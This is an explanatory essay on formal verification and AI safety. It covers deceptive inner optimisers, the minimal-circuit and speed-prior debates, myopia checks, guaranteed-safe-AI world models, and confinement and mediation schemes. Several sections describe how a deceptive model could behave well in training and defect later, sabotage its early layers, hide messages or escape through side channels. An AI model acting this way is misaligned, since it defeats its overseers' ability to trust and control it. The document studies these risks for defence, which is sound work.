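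According to the article, written no later than 2018, the first condition seemed to hold for all systems of the time, although nobody could be sure. That judgement is out of date for a search that uses modern language models, which can write out several plans and compare them. The third and fourth conditions assume an AI that people can already trust, so neither helps people who rely on the verifier because they don't trust the search.

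The second condition suits a verifier best, because a restriction on the language is easy to check. The packet filters in Necula and Lee's experiment had between 8 and 47 instructions and no loops, so they surely could not contain an agent. Arbital gives a much larger example. It suggests, without proof, that a three-layer neural network with no feedback connections and fewer than a trillion neurons will "probably" not contain an inner optimiser.

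Forbidding loops can screen out programs with aims of their own only if the verifier also limits program size. A program that always finishes within a million steps can be rewritten without loops by copying out its steps, and the longer version would pursue the same aim. The permitted library functions also matter, because if one of them calls a large language model, a one-line program can contain whatever the model contains.

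A verifier could instead try to recognise and reject inner optimisers. Arbital warns that a rule against one type may lead the search to the most similar type it misses, which it calls the *nearest unblocked neighbour* problem. Suppose the verifier rejects programs that read the date, to stop them from behaving differently after training. If programs that can tell training from use score well, the search will still favour them, and it might next find one that infers the date from a file's version number. Someone could forbid that too, but the search would then continue among the remaining programs. This danger is smaller if the verifier permits only a short list of harmless operations than if it forbids a list of harmful ones.

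### Are shorter programs safer?

A limit on program length is easy to enforce, but it may not rule out hidden aims, because an optimiser can be very short. A program that tries every sequence of moves in a game and returns the one with the best result takes only a few lines of code, whereas one that plays well without looking ahead may need to store an enormous amount of knowledge about positions.

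In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger argues that the simplest program for a sufficiently complex task is likely to be an optimiser with a simple objective. Most simple objectives aren't what people want, and an optimiser with one of them might do well in training in order to be selected. Hubinger notes that the argument doesn't carry over directly to real machine learning. The argument also measures simplicity without counting running time. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) objects to this measure because a short program may take longer to run than anyone could wait.

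Christiano therefore asked about computation instead of length. A *Boolean circuit* is a loop-free network of simple logic gates, and a *minimal circuit* for a task solves it to the required standard with as few gates as possible. In *Open question*, he asks whether a minimal circuit can be an inner optimiser that performs well only because doing so serves its own aims.

His intuition is that it can't, because the reasoning about whether to perform well wastes gates. Suppose that a circuit has this form:

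if b, then g, else h

Here b is the circuit's test of whether to predict well, g is the good prediction, and h is whatever else would serve its aim. If b is true on every input that counts towards the task, g alone solves the task equally well. Removing b and h leaves a smaller circuit, so the original wasn't minimal. The smaller circuit also lacks the test that could make it stop predicting well.

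This proves the claim only for circuits with such a clear division. Christiano points out that the parts of a circuit may be too entangled to separate, or even cryptographically scrambled so that no efficient procedure could extract g. A smaller circuit might still exist, but proving this would require an argument that doesn't show how to build it. He considers the lack of an exact definition of an inner optimiser an even more serious difficulty.

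The discussion below the post produced some exceptions. Wei Dai asked what a minimal circuit would look like if the task were to have as many descendants as humans do in some range of environments. It would probably pursue useful subgoals directly, such as eating tasty food and making friends, because working out each time how they lead to descendants would take more gates. It would then go on pursuing them in places where they no longer helped. Christiano agreed, and distinguished two types of inner optimiser:

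| Type | What it aims for | Example | Does the intuition apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | something that usually leads to success at the task | eating tasty food, when the task is to have descendants | no |
| Downstream | something that success at the task leads to | surviving selection, when the task is to predict | possibly |

He thought upstream optimisers were more likely but easier to deal with because people can test the program in a wider range of situations. A downstream optimiser has a reason to look for the first chance to misbehave unnoticed.

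Another commenter observed that some tasks require an agent. If the task is to simulate any computer program of a certain size, and one of those programs simulates a person, then even the minimal circuit must simulate that person. Any theorem would have to exclude such tasks.

Even a proof of Christiano's conjecture would be hard to use in a verifier, because someone would have to rule out every smaller circuit. Returning the first accepted program in a fixed order faces the same obstacle. Christiano saw the question mainly as a way to develop better concepts, since almost all realistic learning methods favour simplicity to some extent.

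### Hubinger's counterexample

Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that the answer to Christiano's question is probably yes, because a minimal circuit may itself have to do some learning. For a task such as "classify this image according to these training examples", storing a separate solution for each set of examples takes more gates than a general learning method when there are enough different sets. If each solution took 10,000 gates and the learning method took a million, for instance, the learning method would need fewer gates for more than 100 sets.

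The argument has two assumptions and a construction:

1. There is a set of tasks for which the minimal circuit works by searching for a good *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, and then following it.
2. On at least one of these tasks, the policy it finds is deceptive.
3. Combine all the tasks into one large task, which begins by picking one of the originals at random. A circuit's expected score on the large task equals its average score on the originals.
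4. The circuit that was minimal for the set is therefore also minimal for the large task. It still behaves deceptively when the random choice falls on the bad task, so a single task exists whose minimal circuit is deceptive.

On this account, Christiano's intuition is weak because the fastest way to search for a policy finds whichever policy is easiest to reach, rather than the fastest policy. Hubinger expects the easily reached policy to be simple, with all the dangers of simple programs. People have selected the outer circuit for its small size, but the outer circuit doesn't select inner policies for small size. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee" and compares it to building agents whose successors keep their safety properties.

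One commenter noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive". It would work for any property, such as printing the number 7, and it doesn't need the assumption about searching either. The construction only shows that if the minimal circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, then the minimal circuit for some single task also misbehaves. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the assumptions. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general, and said that the story about searching was meant to make the assumptions plausible.

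Another commenter doubted the first assumption. People use machine learning because they can't write down a good policy, but the minimal circuit is by definition the best one possible, whether or not anyone could find it, so it could contain the good policies and a test for choosing between them. Hubinger replied that this fails for large families of tasks. For example, a step-by-step search is probably faster than looking up stored answers when the task is to find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. The commenter accepted that a pure lookup table would fail, but still expected direct rules of thumb to beat a general search.

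Both positions are still arguments about circuits that nobody has built. The second assumption is especially hard to assess because it requires that a fast learning method produce a deceptive policy, and much of the debate is about whether one would.

Christiano called Hubinger's argument "reasonably convincing" in 2021 but didn't give up on penalising computation. He suggested that, if a safe and competitive way of searching exists, the people or systems that evaluate a program's answers could prefer those that come from a safe search inside the program, provided the evaluators know why unsafe searches are risky. Training would then encourage the program to search safely. He thought it "totally unclear" whether this would work in practice.

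### The speed prior

Few people expect to find truly minimal circuits, so most of the later debate is about merely favouring fast programs. A *prior* assigns each program a weight before any data arrive, and a search with that prior prefers programs with more weight. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, introduced a prior that takes computing time into account, for predicting sequences of data. AI safety researchers use the name for a whole family of such preferences. In the version that Abram Demski discusses in *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (2018), a program of l bits that runs for t steps has a weight proportional to

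2⁻ˡ / t

Running for twice as long therefore costs as much as one extra bit of length.

Demski uses this to argue that inner optimisers have no advantage. A program that finds an n-bit answer by trying all the possibilities needs about 2ⁿ steps, which carries a penalty of n bits. Writing the answer into the program carries the same penalty. He then assumes that a cleverer search must contain enough built-in knowledge to cancel out the time it saves. Under that assumption, an optimiser has at most as much weight as a program that simply contains the answer.

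A commenter refuted the assumption with a standard problem, solving a system of equations in which every unknown is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. With 1,000 unknowns, trying every combination counts as at least 1,000 bits, and so does storing the solution. Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, takes roughly 1,000³ steps, so its total is only about 30 bits plus the length of a fairly short program. A clever search can therefore be both short and fast.

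Gaussian elimination isn't an agent with aims, so the example doesn't show that the speed prior favours inner optimisers. But it does remove Demski's reason for thinking that the speed prior can't favour them. He had already called his argument "very fake" and said he doubted its central assumption.

Hubinger lists the considerations on both sides in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022). The main one in favour is Christiano's point that a deceptive program has to work out that it should perform well, as well as how. He gives three replies:

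- *Memory.* A program that can store the conclusion "perform well for now" only has to look it up, which takes almost no time.
- *Length.* Penalising time alone tends to produce lookup tables that memorise the training data. A practical prior must therefore also favour short programs, and a deceptive program might be short enough to win despite being slower.
- *Inner search.* A fast program may search for other programs without preferring fast ones, as in his counterexample.

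Fast programs can also fail for reasons unrelated to deception. Hubinger imagines training a program to simulate balls bouncing in a box, using examples where the balls mostly hit their near neighbours. A program selected for simplicity would check every pair of balls for collisions, but a fast program will check only neighbouring pairs, so it will go wrong once the balls mix.

The closest thing to experimental evidence is *double descent*, a pattern in which a neural network's performance on new data first improves as the network gets larger, then becomes much worse around the size at which it can only just fit the training data, then improves again. If smaller means faster, choosing the fastest network that fits the data means choosing one of the worst. But a commenter pointed out that these experiments mostly vary a network's width, which has little effect on its speed. Hubinger adds that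 networks with quite different depths can perform equally well, so penalising depth may barely reduce performance. Double descent also concerns performance on new data and doesn't test whether fast networks are less deceptive.

The type of time limit may matter too. In *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022), Paul Colognese contrasts a limit on the maximum computation per task with a penalty on the average. Suppose that the hardest task needs 1,000 steps and an easy one needs 10. A maximum of 1,000 leaves a program 990 spare steps for scheming on the easy task, whereas a penalty on the average would count those steps against it. Colognese reports no experiments, but he suggests applying such a penalty by, for example, rewarding a network for producing its answer in an early layer. He notes that a program that is already deceptive could sabotage its early layers to get more time.

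A verifier can limit the maximum more easily than the average, because it can check a bound on the number of steps. The average depends on which inputs will arrive, which people often don't know in advance.

*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews the debate and concedes that many of the arguments lack formal proofs and that it isn't clear how well they apply to neural networks. According to *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, Hubinger's later view was that deceptive models use more computation, but that pushing models to use less would make them perform too poorly to compete. On present evidence, a speed limit is a reasonable extra precaution, but it doesn't justify trusting a program.

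### Checking how a program works

Another approach is to verify something about a program's reasoning that would make deception impossible or pointless. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* starts from Christiano's notion of *acceptability*. People can be happy with a program that always behaves acceptably and does well on average, and requiring acceptability shouldn't make a hard task much harder. Making an honest mistake or doing nothing interesting is acceptable. Acceptability resembles a safety policy in proof-carrying code, which lets a packet filter select the wrong packets as long as it leaves other memory alone.

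Searching for inputs that cause unacceptable behaviour would miss cases like the factors of RSA-2048. Christiano's solution was to let the searcher describe an input without producing it, for example "an input that contains the factors". Hubinger's version multiplies two estimates:

chance that such an input occurs × chance that the program misbehaves if it does

The training process penalises the program according to the worst description that the searcher can find. To estimate the second probability, an overseer has to see from the program's internals what it would do if its check for the factors succeeded. The overseer can do this for short source code by reading the next branch, but a neural network requires tools that can explain its reasoning. Hubinger concludes that the approach is unlikely to work without them.

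He later focused more on properties of the reasoning itself. His main candidate around 2020 was *myopia*, caring only about the current step. A deceptive program behaves well now to gain something later, so a program that doesn't care about later steps has no motive to deceive. Training would start with a model too weak to be deceptive, and an overseer would check at every stage that the model was still myopic. The check wouldn't have to work on a deceptive model, because training would steer away from non-myopic models before they became deceptive.

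This is an attractive idea, since one property would replace an endless list of forbidden behaviours. But it isn't clear what a verifier should look for. Deleting a program's memory after every run is easy to enforce and might seem to make it myopic, yet a program without memory can still choose today's answer for its effects next year. Myopia in Hubinger's sense concerns what the program's internal search is trying to achieve, and no existing verifier can read that from a large network. (Proofs about simpler properties of networks are possible.)

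Training against a check can also teach a model to pass it without having the property being checked. Hubinger thought this was a manageable form of overfitting as long as the model wasn't yet trying to deceive anyone. His list of hard cases also includes a model that is harmless now but may become deceptive when it has more time to think or learns more about its situation. Another is an acceptable model that may run its own search and find an unacceptable one, as in his argument about circuits.

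Some researchers are trying to define such properties more precisely. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes a way to turn nearly any goal into a *corrigible* one, reportedly without sacrificing performance. A program with a corrigible goal accepts corrections and shutdown through designated channels. If the method works, developers will have a better goal to train for, but a verifier would still have to establish that the trained program pursues that goal and not another.

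### Searching for the missing definition

Hobson's *Brute force searching for alignment* proposes using program search to discover what properties such as corrigibility and non-deceptiveness consist of. It assumes that people already have an AI that can maximise any function they can program, without pursuing aims of its own. They would then proceed as follows:

1. Choose a property that they don't understand but that may have a simple core, such as pursuing a goal that an agent can't directly observe.
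2. Build many small simulated worlds that test for it. In one, an agent has to maximise the number of blue blocks, but the world contains mirrors, so some of the blocks it sees are only reflections.
3. Have the AI search for a single short program, at most a few pages, that does well in all the worlds. The worlds must be varied enough that the program can't rely on stored knowledge and has to learn.
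4. Read the program, work out why it succeeds, and treat the answer as an idea to investigate, not as software to trust.

For example, Hobson expects that a search over 100 different two-player games would rediscover *minimax*, the method of choosing the move whose worst outcome is best. He lists five conditions for the proposal to work. The problem must have a mathematically simple core, people must recognise it when they see it, and it must carry over from toy worlds to real ones. There must also be few simple tricks that work only in toy worlds, and the worlds must be easy to design.

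One commenter doubted that corrigibility and non-deceptiveness have a simple core. Another worried that the search might need an AI so powerful that people would have to solve the problem before using the method.

The proposal also deliberately looks for short programs that pursue goals, which are inner optimisers by Hubinger's definition. Its safeguard is that people read the resulting program instead of running it on anything important. This is much safer with a few pages of code than with millions of network weights, but it depends on the AI doing the search being harmless. An AI with aims of its own could choose, from the short programs that do well in the toy worlds, one whose flaw readers would overlook.

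## Can programs that act in the open world be verified?

Most of the programs discussed so far return a result, and a specification can state which results are correct. A program that controls a machine or acts for its users also changes its surroundings, and people usually care more about those changes than about its output. Proving anything about the changes requires a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the program's actions affect its surroundings.

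Suppose that a program controls the valve of a water tank, which must never contain more than 100 cm of water. Once a minute, the program reads the water level and opens or closes the valve. The world model consists of two rules:

- While the valve is open, the level rises by at most 3 cm a minute.
- While the valve is closed, the level doesn't rise.

The program opens the valve only if the level is 97 cm or lower. From there, the water can reach at most 100 cm before the next reading, and from any higher level it can't rise at all. So if the level starts at 100 cm or below, it never goes above 100 cm.

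If the tank has no lid, however, rain can make it overflow while the valve is closed. The program and the proof would both be correct, but the rule about the closed valve would be false. The world model is therefore part of the trusted base, like the description of a processor. The difference is that engineers build a processor to match its description, which they cannot do with the weather.

### Provably safe systems

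In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose extending proof-carrying code to powerful AI systems and the machines they might use. AI would discover useful algorithms and turn them into code with proofs, and powerful computer chips would run only code with a valid proof. Other machines would be subject to *provable contracts*, in which secure hardware checks a formal rule before each physical action. In one example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA, and spread it with drones. Provable contracts could stop them at several points, because the design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety.

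Tegmark and Omohundro expect the final programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. A network would learn and then write the code, or another AI would extract the algorithm from the network's weights. They argue that such code could run just as efficiently, because the main advantage of neural networks is that they learn well. But they concede that an AI may need human-level general intelligence to turn everything it knows into code, and that by then it may be too late.

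They claim that this is the only path to controllable AI of that kind, partly because of Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation that fits the axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI might find.

The inference holds for a fully described computer with finite memory, although the shortest proof might be too long for anyone to find. It fails when the description is incomplete. Without the rule about the closed valve, nobody could prove that the tank is safe, because the remaining axioms also allow a tank that fills with rain. The real tank may still be indoors and safe, so a missing proof may mean only that the model is too vague.

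### The guaranteed safe AI framework

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of proposals. Each combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which establishes how reliably the AI system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a probability, such as a chance of less than one in a million that the tank overflows this year. They rank world models by how much safety each would provide:

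| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | none, so any assumptions are hidden in the training data |
| 1 | a trained simulator whose workings are opaque |
| 2 | machine-learned models of cause and effect, which people can test against scientific ones |
| 3 | models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
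| 5 | none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

The program that returns the larger of two numbers can reach level 5 because its specification covers only the inputs and the result. The tank program needs a model because its specification also involves water, which is outside the program.

Specifications fall on a similar scale, from none at all, to hand-written rules for limited properties, to a complete account of everything people might want in every context. Engineers routinely write rules that keep robots from colliding. But a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to formalise, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world.

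Dalrymple and colleagues think tests alone can't justify high confidence, because AI systems will encounter situations that nobody tested. They compare this to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, before better theory reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade.

They also show how to allow for errors in the model. Suppose there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. If the program provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, the chance that it does so in reality is at least

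(1 − ε)ⁿ

As with repeated self-modification, small risks at each step add up. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world, so the final guarantee is only as reliable as that evidence.

### Can a world model be good enough?

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out internal faults in the landing software, but they didn't prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed. One analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

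Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers such objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that an inexact model can still support a valid guarantee, as long as it includes everything that might happen. The tank's model, for example, gives only an upper limit of 3 cm a minute on how fast the water will rise. The same reasoning answers Dickson's objection that a proof would need complete data about the initial state of the world. For the tank, it is enough to know that the level starts at or below 100 cm.

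A more cautious model can make the proof impossible, though. If the model allows for steady rain, no way of operating the valve will keep the tank from overflowing. The engineers usefully learn that they have to add a lid or a drain, but many real-world problems have no comparable physical fix.

Ammann also recommends a *runtime monitor*, which compares what happens with what the model predicts, and a simple backup controller that takes over if the two differ. The monitor tests the model on which the guarantee depends, so it is useful even if the guarantee is real, contrary to what a critic commenting on her post argued. If the water rises while the valve is closed, the model is wrong in some way, and there may still be time to open a drain.

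A backup controller can also make the proof easier. In an arrangement called *black-box simplex*, an advanced controller that needn't be verified runs the system as long as the backup could still recover from its actions. In the tank, the advanced controller could open the valve at any time. Before each step, a checker would calculate the highest level the water might reach, and if that was above 100 cm, the backup would close the valve. The verifier then has to check only a step or two ahead. This works well if a safe option is always available, as it is for the tank, but it doesn't help with irreversible actions, such as publishing a secret.

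Dickson accuses advocates of promising a failure rate of 0%. Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that the framework doesn't rely on this, because the specification may include probabilities of harm. He is right about Dalrymple and colleagues, but Dickson's criticism fits Tegmark and Omohundro, who promise that an AI could never do what a proof has ruled out.

Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These can establish which design a machine is supposed to follow, but a signature can't reveal a defective transistor. For dangerous machines, Dickson seems right to conclude that people would also need to inspect them physically.

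### Viruses and human minds

The two sides disagree most about biology. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating a whole human body for years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, very simple cell of 2 billion atoms for 20 minutes of simulated time.

Ammann thinks answering a much narrower question is enough. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could compare every protein it produces with every protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair would let the virus in. Because the model is cautious, this check would also reject some useful gene therapies. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that proposals of this type would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann accepts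 that her plan is beyond current capabilities, but she expects AI to speed up the science.

Even if the check worked, it would cover only infection by a virus. Dickson mentions that someone could also use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a human cell. A reader of Dickson's post pointed out that advocates also have a more modest goal, a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. It wouldn't require simulating the body, but it wouldn't protect against unlisted pathogens.

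Human behaviour may be even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model allow a range of behaviour for each person instead of predicting exactly what they will do. Too narrow a range may make the model wrong, but if the range is so wide that someone who reads an AI's message might do anything, no message is provably safe. In another comment on Ammann's post, a reader asks how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology that avoids both problems.

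Ammann concedes that the framework isn't a promising way to build safe chatbots. She recommends it for areas with a solid scientific basis, such as power grids and supply chains. To stop an AI from hiding messages in its answers, she would require a proof that each answer is the only correct one. The AI could then choose only between giving that answer and giving none, which conveys at most one bit of information. This requirement would exclude most writing and design, where many answers are acceptable.

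Dickson also expects AI to help find proofs long before it helps model the world. AI systems have since become far better at finding proofs. Ammann hopes that AI assistants will draft models and look for gaps in them while human experts check the results, but there is still little evidence that AI can do this for complicated physical systems.

### ARIA's change of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, set up the Safeguarded AI programme to put these ideas into practice, with Dalrymple as its director. Its Technical Area 2 was supposed to develop a general-purpose procedure for using advanced AI with formal safety guarantees. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), a grants listing, gives a budget of £18 million for a single team to lead its second phase.

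ARIA never appointed that team. In an interview ARIA (2025) published in November, Dalrymple said he had agreed to stop the selection because he now expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive soon anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the area as cancelled.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, the programme now concentrates on building an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce formally verified software and other products. By June 2026, ARIA had also decided to shift its applications work mainly towards cybersecurity, and the programme was entering a new phase after Dalrymple's leadership.

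Dalrymple's explanation reflects optimism about AI progress, so the cancellation isn't evidence that the framework can't work. But ARIA has dropped the part of the programme that would have tested the framework as a whole. Cybersecurity is also the application that least needs a model of the physical world.

### Proofs about neural networks

If an AI system contains a neural network, one might try to verify the network itself. Researchers most often try to prove *local robustness*, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the answer. For a network N that classifies pictures, and a particular picture x, the property is:

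for every picture x′, if each pixel of x′ is within ε of the same pixel of x, then N(x′) = N(x)

A simple way to prove such properties is to calculate with ranges, as the eBPF verifier does. In the earlier network x + relu(y − x), relu replaces negative numbers with 0. If x is between 2 and 3 and y is between 5 and 6, then y − x is between 2 and 4, so the output is between 4 and 7. This range is correct but wider than necessary. The output is always between 5 and 6, but the calculation treats the two occurrences of x as independent.

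A more exact method treats positive and negative inputs to relu as separate cases. Here the input is always positive, so the output is x + y − x, which is y. But every relu whose input could have either sign doubles the number of cases, so 100 of them can produce about 10³⁰ cases. Larger networks therefore require approximations, whose errors tend to grow from layer to layer.

According to Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an undated overview, properties like this can be verified in practice only for networks of up to about a million neurons, and only in specialised cases. The figure is rough, but network size is a smaller limitation than how narrow the property is. A proof that small changes to a picture of a stop sign don't affect the network's answer doesn't show that the answer is correct.

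Jason Gross and colleagues tried to prove something more useful in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to return the largest of several numbers, and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. One way to prove such a bound is to run the network on every input. For four numbers between 0 and 63, this takes 64⁴ (about 17 million) runs, and each additional number multiplies the total by 64.

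A *compact proof* uses an explanation of how the network works to cover many inputs at once, for example by showing that the network attends most to the largest number. A better explanation allows a shorter proof or a stronger bound. But for these toy networks, the computation a proof required grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's width. At a cubic rate, a network 100 times as wide requires a million times as much computation. The task also had an exact specification, and there isn't one for honesty or good judgement.

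### Certificates for individual outputs and actions

A narrower alternative is to leave the AI system unverified and check each of its outputs. The proof-carrying contracts described earlier work this way, and SEVerA checks each output of a language model against a small specification.

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes attaching a short cryptographic proof to an AI agent's action. The receiver can check that the action meets an agreed policy without trusting the agent or repeating its calculations. The method first turns the policy into arithmetic, where 0 means true and any positive number means false:

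| Logical statement | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| a = b | (a − b)² |
| A and B | A + B |
| A or B | A × B |
| a number is within a given range | 0 if it is, 1 if it isn't |

In the running example, let m be the result. The first two clauses, m ≥ x and m ≥ y, are range checks. The third, that m equals x or y, becomes the product (m − x)² × (m − y)². If x is 2, y is 5 and m is 5, the range checks give 0 and the product is 9 × 0, so the total is 0 and the result is valid. If m is instead 7, the sum of x and y, the range checks still give 0, but the product is 25 × 4 = 100, so the result is invalid.

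A cryptographic proof system then produces a certificate that the total is 0. It can do this even if some of the data is secret. For instance, a company's agent could prove that an invoice matches an approved order without revealing the order.

The certificate doesn't show that the policy is good or that the translation into arithmetic was correct. A cryptographic proof, unlike an ordinary logical one, also leaves a small chance that a false claim will pass. Gabbay's proposal is mostly mathematical so far, and work on implementing it continues.

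Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, add a permanent record. In their scheme, *proof-carrying output*, a public authority publishes formal rules, and an AI system returns each answer with a proof that it follows from the inputs under those rules. Independent checkers confirm the proof. Before anyone acts on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, rules, answer, proof, time and checker version in a ledger that allows additions but no changes. The user can't alter the committed contents, and nobody else can read them until an auditor has them revealed.

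Avni and colleagues have working examples for calculating tax, checking that self-driving cars comply with rules, and making recommendations transparent. In the tax example, the proof can show that the amount is right for the documents supplied, but not that the documents are genuine. The method also excludes ordinary prose, so it can't certify a chatbot's advice.

### Checking effects as they happen

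A certificate works only if something prevents the program from acting without one. *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) addresses this problem for device drivers, which pass an operating system's requests to hardware. It considers a possibly malicious language model that speeds up the driver by rewriting it for each computer. Every new version would need a new proof, and a proof based on a mistaken description of the hardware wouldn't prevent a harmful command.

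In their design, the driver can only propose commands. A fixed, trusted program called the *mediator* compares each proposal with the original request and sends it to the device only if the specification allows it. Suppose the operating system asks to write eight blocks starting at block 100, but the driver proposes starting at block 200. Both are legitimate places on the disk, so a permission check alone would let the command through. The mediator rejects it because the starting block doesn't match the request. Replacing the driver doesn't weaken this protection, because the mediator stays the same.

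The guarantee is that the specification always allows the sequence of effects. It doesn't ensure that the driver does anything, and it doesn't cover mistakes in the specification or information leaked through timing. Hu and colleagues have not built the system, so its overhead is unknown.

They list six conditions for this approach to work:

- Each command shows which operation it belongs to.
- The mediator can see everything that the rule depends on.
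- It can group commands by operation and put them in order.
- The program has no other way to cause effects.
- The possible outcomes form a complete list.
- Saving data so that it survives a crash is a separate, explicit command.

A command to write specific data to disk for a specific request meets the first condition. A low-level write by a file system doesn't, because the same write could be part of creating a folder, deleting one, or corrupting the disk. A mediator would have to repeat much of the file system's work to tell which it was.

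These conditions also suggest how far the approach could extend to AI agents. A mediator could check that an email goes to an approved address and confirm whether it was sent, but no list could cover everything the recipient might do after reading it.

### Securing the software around an AI

In *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, Quinn Dougherty rejects the goal of expressing good values as a specification and proving that an AI meets it. He expects that an AI under strong pressure to satisfy a formal definition of human values would exploit the definition's flaws. He also regards the work on compact proofs as close to a negative result, because applying it to the largest current models would take far too many resources.

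Dougherty would instead verify the ordinary software that surrounds an AI, such as the programs that control remote access to computers, like SSH, and the systems that run power grids. An AI that escaped its developers' control would then find it harder to spread or take over other machines. He also favours confining AI systems so that they can affect the outside world only by submitting code with a proof that it meets a specification. He thinks a sufficiently advanced AI could probably still escape, for example through side channels such as timing, but he expects AI systems to become superhuman at writing proofs before they become that dangerous.

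This plan makes much better use of verification. Whether a remote-access program admits someone without valid credentials is a question about software that can be specified fairly clearly and requires little modeling of society. Ammann likewise considers secure software one of the most valuable uses of her framework. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but warns that it is no substitute for work on AI safety. A verified remote-access program will still admit an AI that has persuaded an administrator to give it a password.
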